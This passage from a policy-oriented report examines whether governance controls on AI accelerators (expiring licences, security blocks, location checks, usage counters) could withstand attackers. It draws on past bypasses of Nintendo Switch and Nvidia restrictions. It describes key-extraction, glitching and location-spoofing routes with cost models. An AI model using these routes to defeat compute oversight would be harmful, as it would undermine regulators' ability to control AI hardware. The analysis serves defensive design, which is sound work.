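| An added processor core or memory block | Yes, beside a picture of a genuine chip |
| 10 to 100 added logic cells | Probably, unless the attacker carefully preserves the layout |
| Altered wiring with no new gates | No, though an electrical test might |
| Altered doping in existing transistors | No |

A change to a chip's wiring can seriously weaken its encryption. AES-256, a standard cipher, scrambles data in 14 rounds, and a chip may save space by sending the data through the same circuit 14 times. Huang describes a small edit that makes the chip discard the work of all but two rounds. The chip still takes the usual time, uses about the usual power and can decrypt its own messages, so someone would have to analyse the encrypted data to notice the weakness.

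Attackers might also use the spare gates that designers scatter across a chip to let them fix bugs later by changing only the wiring. Huang, following other researchers, proposes connecting the spares to the scan chain, so that the test shows if someone has used one.

Even an SEM misses some changes. Puschner and colleagues tested this with four chips that differed from their design files in 40 places. One group knew where the differences were, and a second had to find them. The second group found all 30 differences on the three chips made with older processes, but only seven of the ten on the 28-nanometre chip, where it also raised 360 false alarms.

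In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures with a better method and found all the changes. But they also discovered pairs of logic cells that do different jobs yet look practically identical from behind. In most pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. The smallest process had the most such pairs. The researchers used them to design a backdoor in an open-source processor that this kind of inspection would not detect. Designers can avoid the problem by leaving the confusable cells out of sensitive chips, with little effect on size or speed.

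Inspectors also need trusted reference images or layout files to compare the chip with. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that interpretation becomes subjective and prone to error without them. Huang hopes that owners of automated machines will publish reference pictures for everyone else. But a match shows only that two chips are alike, so it would not expose a backdoor that the manufacturer had built into every copy.

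Manufacturers would have to help in other ways too. They usually keep their test patterns secret and permanently disable the scan chain before selling the chip, because an attacker could use the chain to read out the chip's contents. The university group that read the Nintendo 64's lockout chip did so through a test mode of this kind. Huang suggests letting the buyer run the test and then disable the chain.

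Infrared inspection may not work at all on the newest processors. Chip makers are starting to run power wiring across the back of the die, and Huang says that IRIS can't image what lies beneath it. He knows of no reliable way, apart from X-ray ptychography, to check that the most advanced chips have been built correctly.

Huang would therefore keep important keys out of such processors and put them in a separate security chip, made on a 22- or 28-nanometre process that people can inspect. This might also suit a treaty inspector, but larger features are easier for an attacker to read too. Huang leaves that problem aside. He says "you can't win that game anyways" about making a chip that resists any amount of probing by a thief. IRIS is meant to show whether someone altered a chip before delivery.

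## Nvidia restrictions that fell without opening the die

Infrared photographs show where a graphics processor's parts are, but a person may not need to know that to remove a restriction. People have bypassed three well-known restrictions on Nvidia processors without exposing the silicon. They used a USB port to run unapproved software on the Nintendo Switch, a driver to get around a limit on cryptocurrency mining, and a soldering station to increase the memory on a graphics card.

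### A mistake in the Switch's boot ROM

Nintendo's Switch console, launched in 2017, runs on Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip that combines processor cores with a graphics processor. To let the console run only software Nintendo had approved, the chip's boot ROM checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on. Someone who takes over the boot ROM can skip all the later checks.

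The boot ROM includes a recovery mode, which lets a factory load software over USB into a new or broken device. The mode is supposed to accept only signed commands. Temkin (2018) reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that, when answering certain routine USB requests, the boot ROM copied as much data as the attached computer asked for, without checking that the data would fit. The excess overwrote the record of where the processor should resume its program, so the attached computer could make it run unsigned code.

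Breaking in this early also exposed the chip's keys, because the boot ROM hadn't yet blocked other software from reading them. Another group that had found the flaw, fail0verflow, reported in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that an attacker could extract every key on the device and the boot ROM itself. This took a computer, a USB cable and a scrap of metal, whereas neviksti had needed a microscope to read the Game Boy's boot ROM.

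Nvidia couldn't repair the consoles it had already supplied chips for. Only the factory can make small corrections to the Tegra X1's boot ROM, and it then burns a fuse that blocks any more. In her report, Temkin proposed no solution for devices in customers' hands and suggested telling owners so they could switch to something else. She still defended permanent boot code, pointing out in remarks published by Kotaku Australia that if the code could change after sale, an attacker with a good enough exploit could change it too.

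The flaw became public in April 2018, just over a year after the console went on sale, but several groups already knew about it. fail0verflow had told Google, which used Tegra chips in Android devices, and was waiting out a 90-day deadline when someone else published the flaw two days before it expired. Temkin, who belonged to a volunteer group called ReSwitched, had planned to publish in June, or sooner if another group did. A third group, Team Xecuter, intended to sell a modification. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) covered the release of Temkin's code, and SecurityWeek reported that she had accepted no reward. Because several groups had found the flaw independently, Nintendo could hardly have kept it quiet by persuading one researcher to wait.

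HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail* reports that consoles with corrected chips later reached shops, but older consoles and other Tegra devices remained vulnerable. In *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, Lu (2022) used the flaw to plan the repair of an Nvidia television box that officially only Nvidia's factories could revive, because only they had the signing key. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, now cites the Switch as an example of a security foundation that nobody can patch.

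### The security processor

The Tegra X1 contains a separate security processor, the TSEC, which Nvidia had included mainly to manage copy protection on the video output. It has its own memory, keys and signature check. In November 2018 Nintendo released a software update that put the TSEC in charge of starting the console. The TSEC stopped the compromised boot processor, decrypted the next program with keys that hackers didn't have, and restarted the boot processor with that program. In theory, this restored security even if an attacker had controlled the boot processor beforehand.

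The repair held for about two months at most. *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021) recounts that the TSEC inspected the rest of the chip before decrypting anything, to make sure it was in a genuine Switch start-up. The researchers used the chip's memory controls to give the TSEC copies of the data it checked for, and it then decrypted the program for them. Nintendo closed this route in its next major update, but SciresM and a collaborator, motezazer, had meanwhile found a weakness in how the TSEC checked signatures. With a further trick, discovered less than a day before that update came out, they got the update's new keys as well.

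SciresM and hexkyz worried that Nintendo would fix these flaws too, so they turned to the ROM inside the TSEC that performs the signature check. This ROM is execute-only, so the processor can run its code but no software can read it. They worked out its behaviour by interfering with it thousands of times, recording what it left in memory, and using leftover debugging features to find where each instruction began. In February 2019 they got it to accept a signature of their choosing. They estimated that the work took them 300 to 400 hours combined.

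The researchers never obtained the ROM's code, and suspect that doing so would take a microscope. The TSEC mixed a secret unique to each chip into one of the console's keys, which hexkyz and SciresM describe as "a protection against microscope attacks". The secret made little difference, because the researchers could make any console's TSEC do the calculation for them.

Nintendo couldn't withdraw its faulty code either, because the TSEC has no way to revoke a signed program without new hardware, according to Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*. vbe0201's *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* explains that an attacker could therefore load an old, flawed program with a valid signature, even if Nintendo had since issued a better one.

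After hexkyz and SciresM published their account in November 2021, plutooo disclosed a more complete result. *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC* describes lowering the running chip's voltage until its encryption circuit made mistakes, then calculating the keys from a few thousand faulty results. The voltage control was built into the console, so the attack didn't need the equipment that Muench or Courdesses used on the RP2350. The secret values plutooo obtained included Nvidia's key for signing TSEC programs. plutooo published fingerprints of 64 of these values, which would let anyone who already had the values confirm them without revealing them to everyone else.

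That key was in the console because the TSEC supported only AES, which uses the same key to make a signature and to check it. Every chip that checked Nvidia's signatures therefore had to contain the key needed to forge them. If Nvidia had used public-key signatures, like those in the RP2350's secure boot, the console would not have contained a signing key for plutooo to recover. Public-key signatures alone might not have stopped hexkyz and SciresM, who interfered with the check itself.

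*Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019) also describes exposing the TSEC's secrets, so the skill wasn't limited to one pair of friends. All of this work required only the lowest level of equipment, and most of it needed no laboratory.

The flaw matters beyond games consoles because the TSEC is built around Falcon, a small processor that Nvidia has used throughout its graphics chips. hexkyz and SciresM found the same weakness in the unit that manages power for the Tegra's graphics processor, and recovered that unit's signing key, which differs from the TSEC's. They consider it a hardware fault in every Falcon with the security extension. However, they mention a 2016 Nvidia talk about moving its security hardware to RISC-V, another processor design, so their result is weak evidence about the company's latest accelerators.

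### The mining limiter

The second restriction is the closest public precedent for a usage limit on a graphics processor. In early 2021, people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for doing large numbers of calculations, and gamers couldn't find any. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would detect the characteristics of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, without slowing games. Nvidia would sell separate cards to miners.

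Nvidia told reporters that the mining limit was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explains that the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card), the processor and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake. Nvidia also signed the drivers and firmware, so a miner couldn't just edit out the limit.

The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that less than three weeks later Nvidia sent developers and Windows testers a driver containing code meant for internal use, which turned the limiter off in some configurations. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and had no expiry date.

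The damage was partial because the driver ran on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. Other checks also still worked, such as one that detected the narrow connections miners used to attach many cards to one computer.

*NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith 2021) describes how Nvidia repaired the throttle. Cards shipped from the middle of May would not work with any driver older than a corrected one. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse in the new processors to make them reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware would require a newer driver. He compared this to how consoles such as the Switch are secured. Cards already sold could keep using the leaked driver, and nothing on the box distinguished old cards from new.

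Nvidia extended the revised limiter to most of the RTX 30 series, and independent programmers began to get around it. In August 2021, NiceHash, a company that makes mining software and runs a market for computing power, announced a way to reach 70% of full mining speed. In May 2022 it reached 100% on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed the result. The two exceptions had a third version of the limiter, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash soon got them to 90%.

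The revised limiter thus kept miners from reaching full speed for about a year, but it held them to half speed for only about three months. Even a partial workaround was well worth having. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day, at which rate a card bought at its official price of $329 would pay for itself in 66 days. If the lost half of the speed was worth at least $2.50 a day and mining stayed as profitable, restoring it on a thousand cards would bring in more than $900,000 a year, a return that few of the hobbyists who opened old arcade chips could have expected.

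NiceHash had a commercial reason to succeed. It promised customers "more profits than any other mining software on the market" on limited cards, in an announcement that Wccftech reproduced. KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia’s RTX 30 LHR GPUs* points out that NiceHash didn't publish its method, probably to keep competitors from copying it.

That secrecy makes it hard to say exactly what failed or what the research cost. NiceHash may have found a way to avoid the mining detection, or a fault in the driver or firmware. It could also have learned something by examining a chip, although nothing suggests that it did. It gave customers a program they could run on an ordinary card without altering the hardware. Even if the research was expensive, unlocking each extra card cost almost nothing.

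In October 2022 Nvidia removed the limiter with a new driver, whose release notes didn't mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Ethereum had abandoned mining the month before. *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that PC Gamer's test card, mining a related currency, sped up from 75 to over 103 million calculations a second but still lost money.

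This history is an imperfect guide to how a governance feature would fare. Nvidia was trying to make its cards less attractive to miners, so a limiter that only reduced their profits could still help. The limiter also had to work without affecting other uses of the card, so it had to recognise mining from the calculations themselves. A licence that restricted all use of an accelerator wouldn't have that problem, but it would still depend on signed firmware and on the maker never releasing the wrong version.

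### Graphics cards with twice the memory

Some repair shops in China modify the circuit board but leave the die in its package. In August 2025 the hardware-review channel Gamers Nexus released a documentary about the trade in Nvidia processors there, including a shop that rebuilt graphics cards. Such shops take the processor off an RTX 4090, solder it to a new board and double the memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes.

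Nvidia has a commercial reason to limit the 4090's memory. Large AI models need a lot of memory, and Nvidia sells a professional card with the same type of processor and 48 gigabytes for several times the price. The 4090 came out in late 2022, and rebuilt 48-gigabyte versions were on sale by 2025. The limit largely came from how many memory chips the board could hold. An ordinary 4090 has twelve, all on one side, and the replacement boards have room for twelve more on the other.

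The work takes considerable skill because the processor's package connects to the board through thousands of small solder balls underneath, where a soldering iron can't reach. The technician has to heat the whole package evenly enough to melt all the solder without warping it, clean both surfaces, apply new solder and line everything up again. One bad connection can stop the card from working. Repair shops that do this as a business must succeed often enough to pay for the expensive processors they ruin.

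A control therefore shouldn't rely on an accelerator staying on its original board. If the control depends on another chip, a sensor or an antenna on that board, a shop with these skills may be able to move the processor to a board without it. The same skills would help someone prepare a large chip for a laboratory attack. However, the memory upgrade itself can't be done the same way on Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, because their main memory sits inside the package beside the processor.

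A rebuilt card is weak evidence that the shops can defeat cryptographic controls. The card needs firmware that can use the extra memory, and Nvidia's cards check their firmware's signature, but the shops could pass that check with, for example, firmware that Nvidia had signed for a similar card with more memory. Any key or check inside the processor moves with it to the new board and works as before. Removing such a control would still take a flaw like the one in the Switch's boot ROM, or a way to read the key.

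### Which layer failed

| Restriction | Layer that failed | Who got past it | How long it held | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: approved software only | Boot ROM | Several independent groups | About a year before the flaw was public | A computer and a USB cable |
| Switch: restart through the TSEC | Signed programs, then the TSEC's ROM | Independent researchers | Two months at most | 300 to 400 hours for the ROM |
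| RTX 3060: first mining limiter | Driver | Nvidia, by mistake | Under three weeks | Nothing |
| RTX 30 series: revised limiter | Software or firmware, method unpublished | NiceHash | Three months to 70% speed, a year to 100% | Unknown |
| RTX 4090: 24 gigabytes of memory | Board | Repair shops | About two years | A card, a new board, memory chips and skilled labour |

Nobody opened the die in any of these cases, so they can't show how often the die is the weak point. But even on several chips that people did open, attacks succeeded by other means. Attackers got into the Nintendo 64's lockout chip through its test mode and used software to copy decrypted games from Capcom's CPS2 boards, and most of the winning attacks on the RP2350 made the chip malfunction while it was running. Reading a die is slow and may destroy it, so an attacker has good reason to try other methods first.

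The layers also differ in how easily the maker can fix them once a restriction has been bypassed. A driver is the easiest to correct, but a new version helps only if the processor rejects the old one. Nvidia could add that requirement only to cards it hadn't yet shipped. A mistake in a boot ROM lasts as long as the chip does. Nvidia could have used a signature to tie each processor to its original board, but that would also have stopped honest repairers from replacing a broken part.

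## Testing proposed accelerator controls against the record

Nvidia's mining limiter only had to make some cards less attractive to miners, but a governance feature on an AI accelerator would have to last for years against owners with a strong reason to remove it. Few such features exist yet, but engineers have described several in enough detail to check them against what people have already done to other chips.

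### The main proposals

The simplest proposal is a licence that expires. The accelerator works only while its owner keeps renewing the licence with a regulator or other authoriser. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms, including a scheme from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed processor to 1% of its normal performance. An expiring licence works even if the owner of a smuggled accelerator keeps it offline, where a shutdown command would never reach it.

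*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes repeating the licence check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across each accelerator. Every block would do a minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop doing it without a licence. The licensing process has four steps.

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the owner passes it to the authoriser.
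2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is in its mask ROM.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence, provided the nonce is less predictable than Mifare Classic's challenges. Petrie calculates that a random nonce would have about a 10^-25 chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones. An attacker might try to make the nonces less random, so the design can combine several sources of randomness.

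Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 accelerator. Ansari thinks blocks this small can't include good protection against glitches and side-channel attacks. But blocks five times larger would still take up only 2.5% of the chip.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would place a separate guarantee processor in a protected enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. The processor could enforce licences, count operations and produce signed records of a model's training. If its sensors detected an intrusion, it would wipe its secrets and could blow fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. One enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of exposed circuits, but an attacker would have only that enclosure to defeat. FlexHEG's designers expect that reaching a high level of physical security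 could take several years.

Usage counters would cost the least, because accelerators already count their operations to help engineers find faults. A regulator could read the totals, or the chip could stop when it reaches a licensed maximum. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest option against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and they were not designed to resist tampering.

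A location check relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the accelerator a challenge, the accelerator signs it, and the server times the reply. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the signer is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Relaying the challenge to a more distant chip only adds delay. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

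### Law and software in December 2026

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* describes an early plan by Representative Bill Foster, who once designed chips, to track exported accelerators and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a cosponsor, focuses on tracking.

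The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require a new circuit. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections, statements by the company, or signals from the chip that reveal its location. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported accelerators, using techniques already feasible when the Act becomes law. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reads it as letting the department choose only one method.

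The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately took the opposite view but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about it.

On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed a report that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, and negotiators expected to release the text within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act was therefore likely to pass but was not yet law. If the final version keeps the March deadline, the requirement would apply by about the end of 2027.

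Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, began in 2025 as an optional service (PC Guide, *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*). The customer installs it, and it uses the processor's confidential computing feature, a protected mode in which the chip can sign statements about itself (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI processors) outside the United States. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

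Fleet Intelligence helps customers prove where their chips are, but it can't shut them down. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches or hardware tracking. A smuggler can keep using the chips without installing the software. The new requirement mainly makes it suspicious when a declared data centre stops reporting.

Stronger controls are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A design started now would therefore have to resist the tools attackers have in the 2030s.

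### Who could attack them

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. The last column compares them with people who have already used similar methods, mostly on simpler chips.

| Tier | Attackers | Attacks that Ansari considers realistic | Who has done similar work without state backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Changing firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flawed licence checks | NiceHash, fail0verflow |
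| 2 | Well-funded groups that are not states | Measuring power use or radio emissions, causing voltage glitches | Muench, Cullen |
| 3 | States with semiconductor laboratories | Opening many chips, probing them, editing circuits with an ion beam, full reverse engineering | CAPS0ff, Tarnovsky, Svarichevsky and Venn |

Ansari's third tier is wrong about who can do this work. CAPS0ff opened chips on a hobby budget, Tarnovsky probed a working security chip while running a small firm, and Svarichevsky and Venn edited a powered chip with a privately owned ion beam. Several American universities also rent out ion beams by the hour. No case here involves fully reverse engineering a large modern processor, so the tier may still be right about that.

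Petrie makes a safer assumption about attackers. The main threat considered in Petrie's design is a secret project without state backing that has about $1 billion and is trying to unlock at least 10,000 accelerators. Petrie expects such a project to consider ion-beam editing, and treats a state as an even harder opponent.

Ansari may also be too optimistic about the lowest tier. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop many commercial attackers, but they didn't protect Nvidia's first mining limiter or the Switch.

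Ansari's tiers are easier to defend if they apply only to accelerators. Accelerators use processes below 7 nanometres, and Petrie notes that features at that scale are smaller than most ion-beam editing tools can resolve. Tarnovsky's chip and the RP2350 have much larger features. Hobbyists also learned on chips that cost pennies or a few dollars, and most needed to succeed only a few times. Nobody in the published cases opened and modified thousands of working chips one by one.

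These differences protect an accelerator to varying degrees. An attacker may not need to touch its smallest features, since the upper wiring is much coarser. IOActive read the RP2350's antifuses without being able to see the tiny holes that stored the data. The price of practice chips would stop most hobbyists, but a project that wanted 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would already be spending $300 million and could afford to ruin some.

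Scale is the best argument for Ansari's position. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Whether an attacker would have to do that depends on what each chip contains.

### What a successful attacker would get

A public key in mask ROM is the safest item to store, because reading it does no harm. Mask ROM also protects it from software changes, so an attacker would have to replace the key or alter the circuit that uses it.

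Two random 256-bit keys differ in about 128 places, so an attacker substituting their own key would have to change about 128 bits in each security block. Forcing the block to accept every licence would probably take fewer edits. Petrie therefore suggests placing the checking circuit right beside the logic it controls, so that a careless cut ruins both, and keeping more than one copy of the usage counter.

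The matching private key becomes the most valuable secret in the system, because a thief who steals it from the authoriser can license every chip that accepts it without physically opening any of them. To protect the key, Petrie proposes storing it in secure hardware, requiring several parties to approve its use, and giving different batches of chips different keys. With ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the chips.

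Storing the same secret on every accelerator would be much worse, because extracting it from one would expose them all, as with the signing key in the Switch's security processor.

A per-device key in fuses or antifuses is much safer. According to the RAND work that Ansari cites, the H100 already has one and uses it as the basis for checking firmware and signing reports. If its memory resembled the RP2350's, someone might be able to read the key with a rented ion beam. But IOActive's method destroys the chip, so it wouldn't help an owner who wanted to keep that accelerator running without a licence, though it could still help someone forge the accelerator's reports.

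Petrie would also give some security blocks secret keys, in case a quantum computer or a mathematical discovery breaks the public-key system. Each key would be different, so destroying one chip to read its keys would not unlock another. But the authoriser would need a copy of every key to issue licences, and anyone who stole those copies could unlock all of those blocks without a microscope.

Keeping the algorithm secret adds little security. An accelerator's small features would make the algorithm harder to recover than Mifare Classic's cipher, but an attacker would need to recover it only once. A regulator would gain more by publishing the algorithm for outside review.

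A battery-backed key is the hardest of these to read from a dead chip, because it is lost when the power is cut. Capcom's keys had this protection, but attackers got around it without reading the memory. Battery power would be more useful if each accelerator had its own key and an enclosure that erased the key on intrusion. But a flat battery or a false alarm would then disable an honest owner's accelerator.

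### How one device key could fool an inspector

An accelerator proves its identity by signing a random challenge with its private key. It can add a report of its location, firmware or recent work to the signed message. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine accelerator. But a valid signature proves only that the signer has the private key, so anyone who extracts the key can make an ordinary computer pose as that accelerator.

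An extracted key does the most damage if the verifier accepts any genuine accelerator without checking which one it is. Suppose a company sends an encrypted AI model only to accelerators that prove they are genuine and running approved firmware. Someone who extracted one accelerator's unique key could use it to make a thousand unapproved machines give the same proof.

An owner who extracts an accelerator's key without destroying the chip can defeat a location check by having a cheap computer in an approved country answer the challenges while the accelerator runs somewhere else. The timing test would correctly measure the distance to that computer but couldn't reveal that the accelerator had moved.

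Duplicate detection limits the first kind of fraud. The verifier records which key signed each report and looks for activity that one chip couldn't produce. Reports signed with the same key might come from two continents within a few milliseconds, or show more work in a day than one accelerator can do. Either would reveal that several machines were using the key.

This doesn't catch a decoy if the real accelerator stays silent or no longer exists, but it does force the attacker to extract a separate key for every false identity. If each extraction destroys a $30,000 accelerator and takes $2,000 of labour, a thousand false identities cost $32 million. An inspector who visits the site may still notice that the supposed accelerators are ordinary computers.

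Revocation deals with keys already known to be compromised. The manufacturer or regulator puts the key on a public list, and verifiers stop accepting its signatures. If each accelerator has its own key, revoking one affects only that accelerator. Nintendo could not do this with the Nintendo 64 because it relied on a shared secret.

Revoking a stolen key can't help until someone discovers the theft, and reports signed before then may be false. Verifiers also need an up-to-date list of revoked keys, which is difficult for equipment that stays offline. Revoking a key that a thief copied would also disable the honest owner's accelerator, so the owner would need a way to prove what happened and get a replacement.

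### What it costs to modify many chips

A simple model shows when scale protects an accelerator. Let *m* be the labour cost of each attempt to modify a chip, *C* the price of the chip and *p* the chance of ruining it. An attempt costs *m* + *pC* on average, counting the value of ruined chips, and succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. The added cost of each working modified chip is therefore

(*m* + *pC*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

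Suppose that labour costs $2,000, the chip costs $30,000 and one attempt in five ruins it. These are illustrative values, though the labour cost is close to estimates for repeating Tarnovsky's and IOActive's attacks. The added cost is

($2,000 + 0.2 × $30,000) ÷ 0.8 = $10,000.

This is on top of the $30,000 cost of the surviving chip. The attacker also has to develop the method, which costs $500,000 under the table's assumptions. If the chips share a secret that the attacker can use through software, this one-off cost is the only one.

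| Added cost per working chip | 100 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip needs modifying | $15,000 | $10,050 |
| All chips share a secret | $5,000 | $50 |

With a shared secret, unlocking 10,000 accelerators costs $500,000. Modifying them separately costs $100.5 million and ruins about 2,500 others, but $100.5 million is still well within the budget of the $1 billion project that Petrie wants to stop.

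The model therefore doesn't support Ansari's claim that working on thousands of chips is economically implausible. With these values, modification adds about a third to an accelerator's price. A company would probably comply if buying a cheap licence let it avoid that cost, but one that couldn't legally get accelerators at all might be glad to pay it.

The result depends heavily on the share of chips that attackers ruin. If they ruined only 5%, the cost of labour and ruined chips would fall to about $3,700 per working chip. If they ruined 50%, it would rise to $34,000, more than the price of a new accelerator. Nobody in these cases has measured how often modifying an accelerator ruins it, so the model can't show which figure is realistic. The model gives no finite cost for IOActive's method, because that method leaves no chip working.

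Petrie's many security blocks would raise the breakage rate. Suppose an attacker has to make 1,000 separate edits to a chip, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining it. The chip's chance of surviving is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Even if all 1,000 edits cost only $2,000 in labour, which is probably far too low, the added cost would be about $57,000 per working chip, excluding development costs.

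This protection works only if the attacker has to defeat the blocks separately. If every block has the same mistake in its licence check, an attacker may be able to exploit all of them with one piece of software. The cost for 10,000 chips would then be closer to $50 each than to $57,000. Petrie proposes putting several different designs on each chip, with different layouts and different cryptography, so that one mistake doesn't affect every block.

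A disturbance to the power supply could also reach many blocks at once. Petrie proposes randomising the timing of the blocks' checks and adding circuits that detect glitches. Ledger Donjon's laser attack on the revised RP2350 is a reason for caution, because it got past the chip's improved defences. But that attack had to defeat only one chip's protections, and nobody has publicly tested a chip with thousands of independent checks.

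### Preventing tampering or detecting it

Ansari recommends tamper evidence over tamper-proofing. A tamper-proof accelerator would have to defeat every physical attack, which no chip in the record has been shown to do. Tamper evidence only requires that an inspector can later tell if an attack succeeded. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material but can't physically stop them from doing so.

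The record partly supports this approach. People who modify a die usually have to remove material from it, and an ion beam leaves cuts that an inspector with an electron microscope could find. Erasing those cuts is much harder than making them. The attacker also has to hide the changes on every modified chip, because an inspector only needs to find one.

Random sampling makes large-scale cheating risky. If a fraction *f* of the accelerators at a large site have been modified, and inspectors always recognise a modified one, the chance of finding at least one among *n* samples is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

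| Share of chips modified | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost if testing destroys $30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |

Assuming perfect recognition is generous. Infrared pictures don't show small wiring changes, and inspectors with electron microscopes have missed some too. Attacks like those on the Switch, which needed no change to the die, leave little to find with either method.

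Inspectors also have to reach the accelerators before the owner can hide them. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could swap modified chips for untouched ones. A registry of serial numbers and per-device keys would make this harder, but only if inspectors checked both.

Tamper evidence therefore suits a treaty or a domestic regulator better than it suits export control. A country that has agreed to inspections has something to lose if inspectors find a modified chip, whereas a smuggler has already broken the rules and won't let anyone inspect the chips. A control on smuggled accelerators has to stop the owner from using them or make using them too expensive.

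The two approaches can work together. An expiring licence would limit how long a stolen accelerator was useful, while seals and inspections would discourage the operator of a declared data centre from modifying its chips. The FlexHEG enclosure is meant to combine them by erasing secrets on intrusion and showing damage afterwards. An attacker could still defeat FlexHEG through a software flaw without disturbing the enclosure.

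Evidence of tampering doesn't help much against a compromised factory. Ansari considers such a factory the more serious threat from states, because one change to a design can spread to a whole production run. The chips would then all look alike, and none would show signs of later interference. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of the finished chips and comparing them with it. The designer would also have to avoid the look-alike logic cells that Dorschel and colleagues found.

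### How AI changes the labour

AI tools could reduce the work of understanding a chip without making it much easier to open. As image recognition improves, software can do more of the transcribing and tracing that CAPS0ff's volunteers and Nohl's team did by eye. Language models can also help explain unfamiliar firmware, whether it came from a photograph or an ordinary memory chip.

In a 2026 reanalysis, Dorschel and colleagues found changes that an earlier team had missed in the same images. This gives an idea of how much image reading has improved, and the gain took no extra chips or microscope time. The reanalysis didn't measure how many hours an AI system would save in attacking an accelerator.

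Such savings would mostly reduce the one-off cost in the model. If AI cut that cost from $500,000 to $100,000, unlocking 10,000 chips through a shared secret would cost $10 each instead of $50. Modifying the same number separately would still cost $10,010 each, down from $10,050, because the attacker would have to handle every chip and would ruin some. For 100 chips, either method would cost $4,000 less per chip.

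AI could have a larger effect by finding a flaw that can be exploited without physical work. Someone who extracts an accelerator's firmware can use software to search it for mistakes in the licence check, and a successful exploit might work on every chip with that firmware. Designers can use the same tools before they release the chip, which is especially important for code in a boot ROM.
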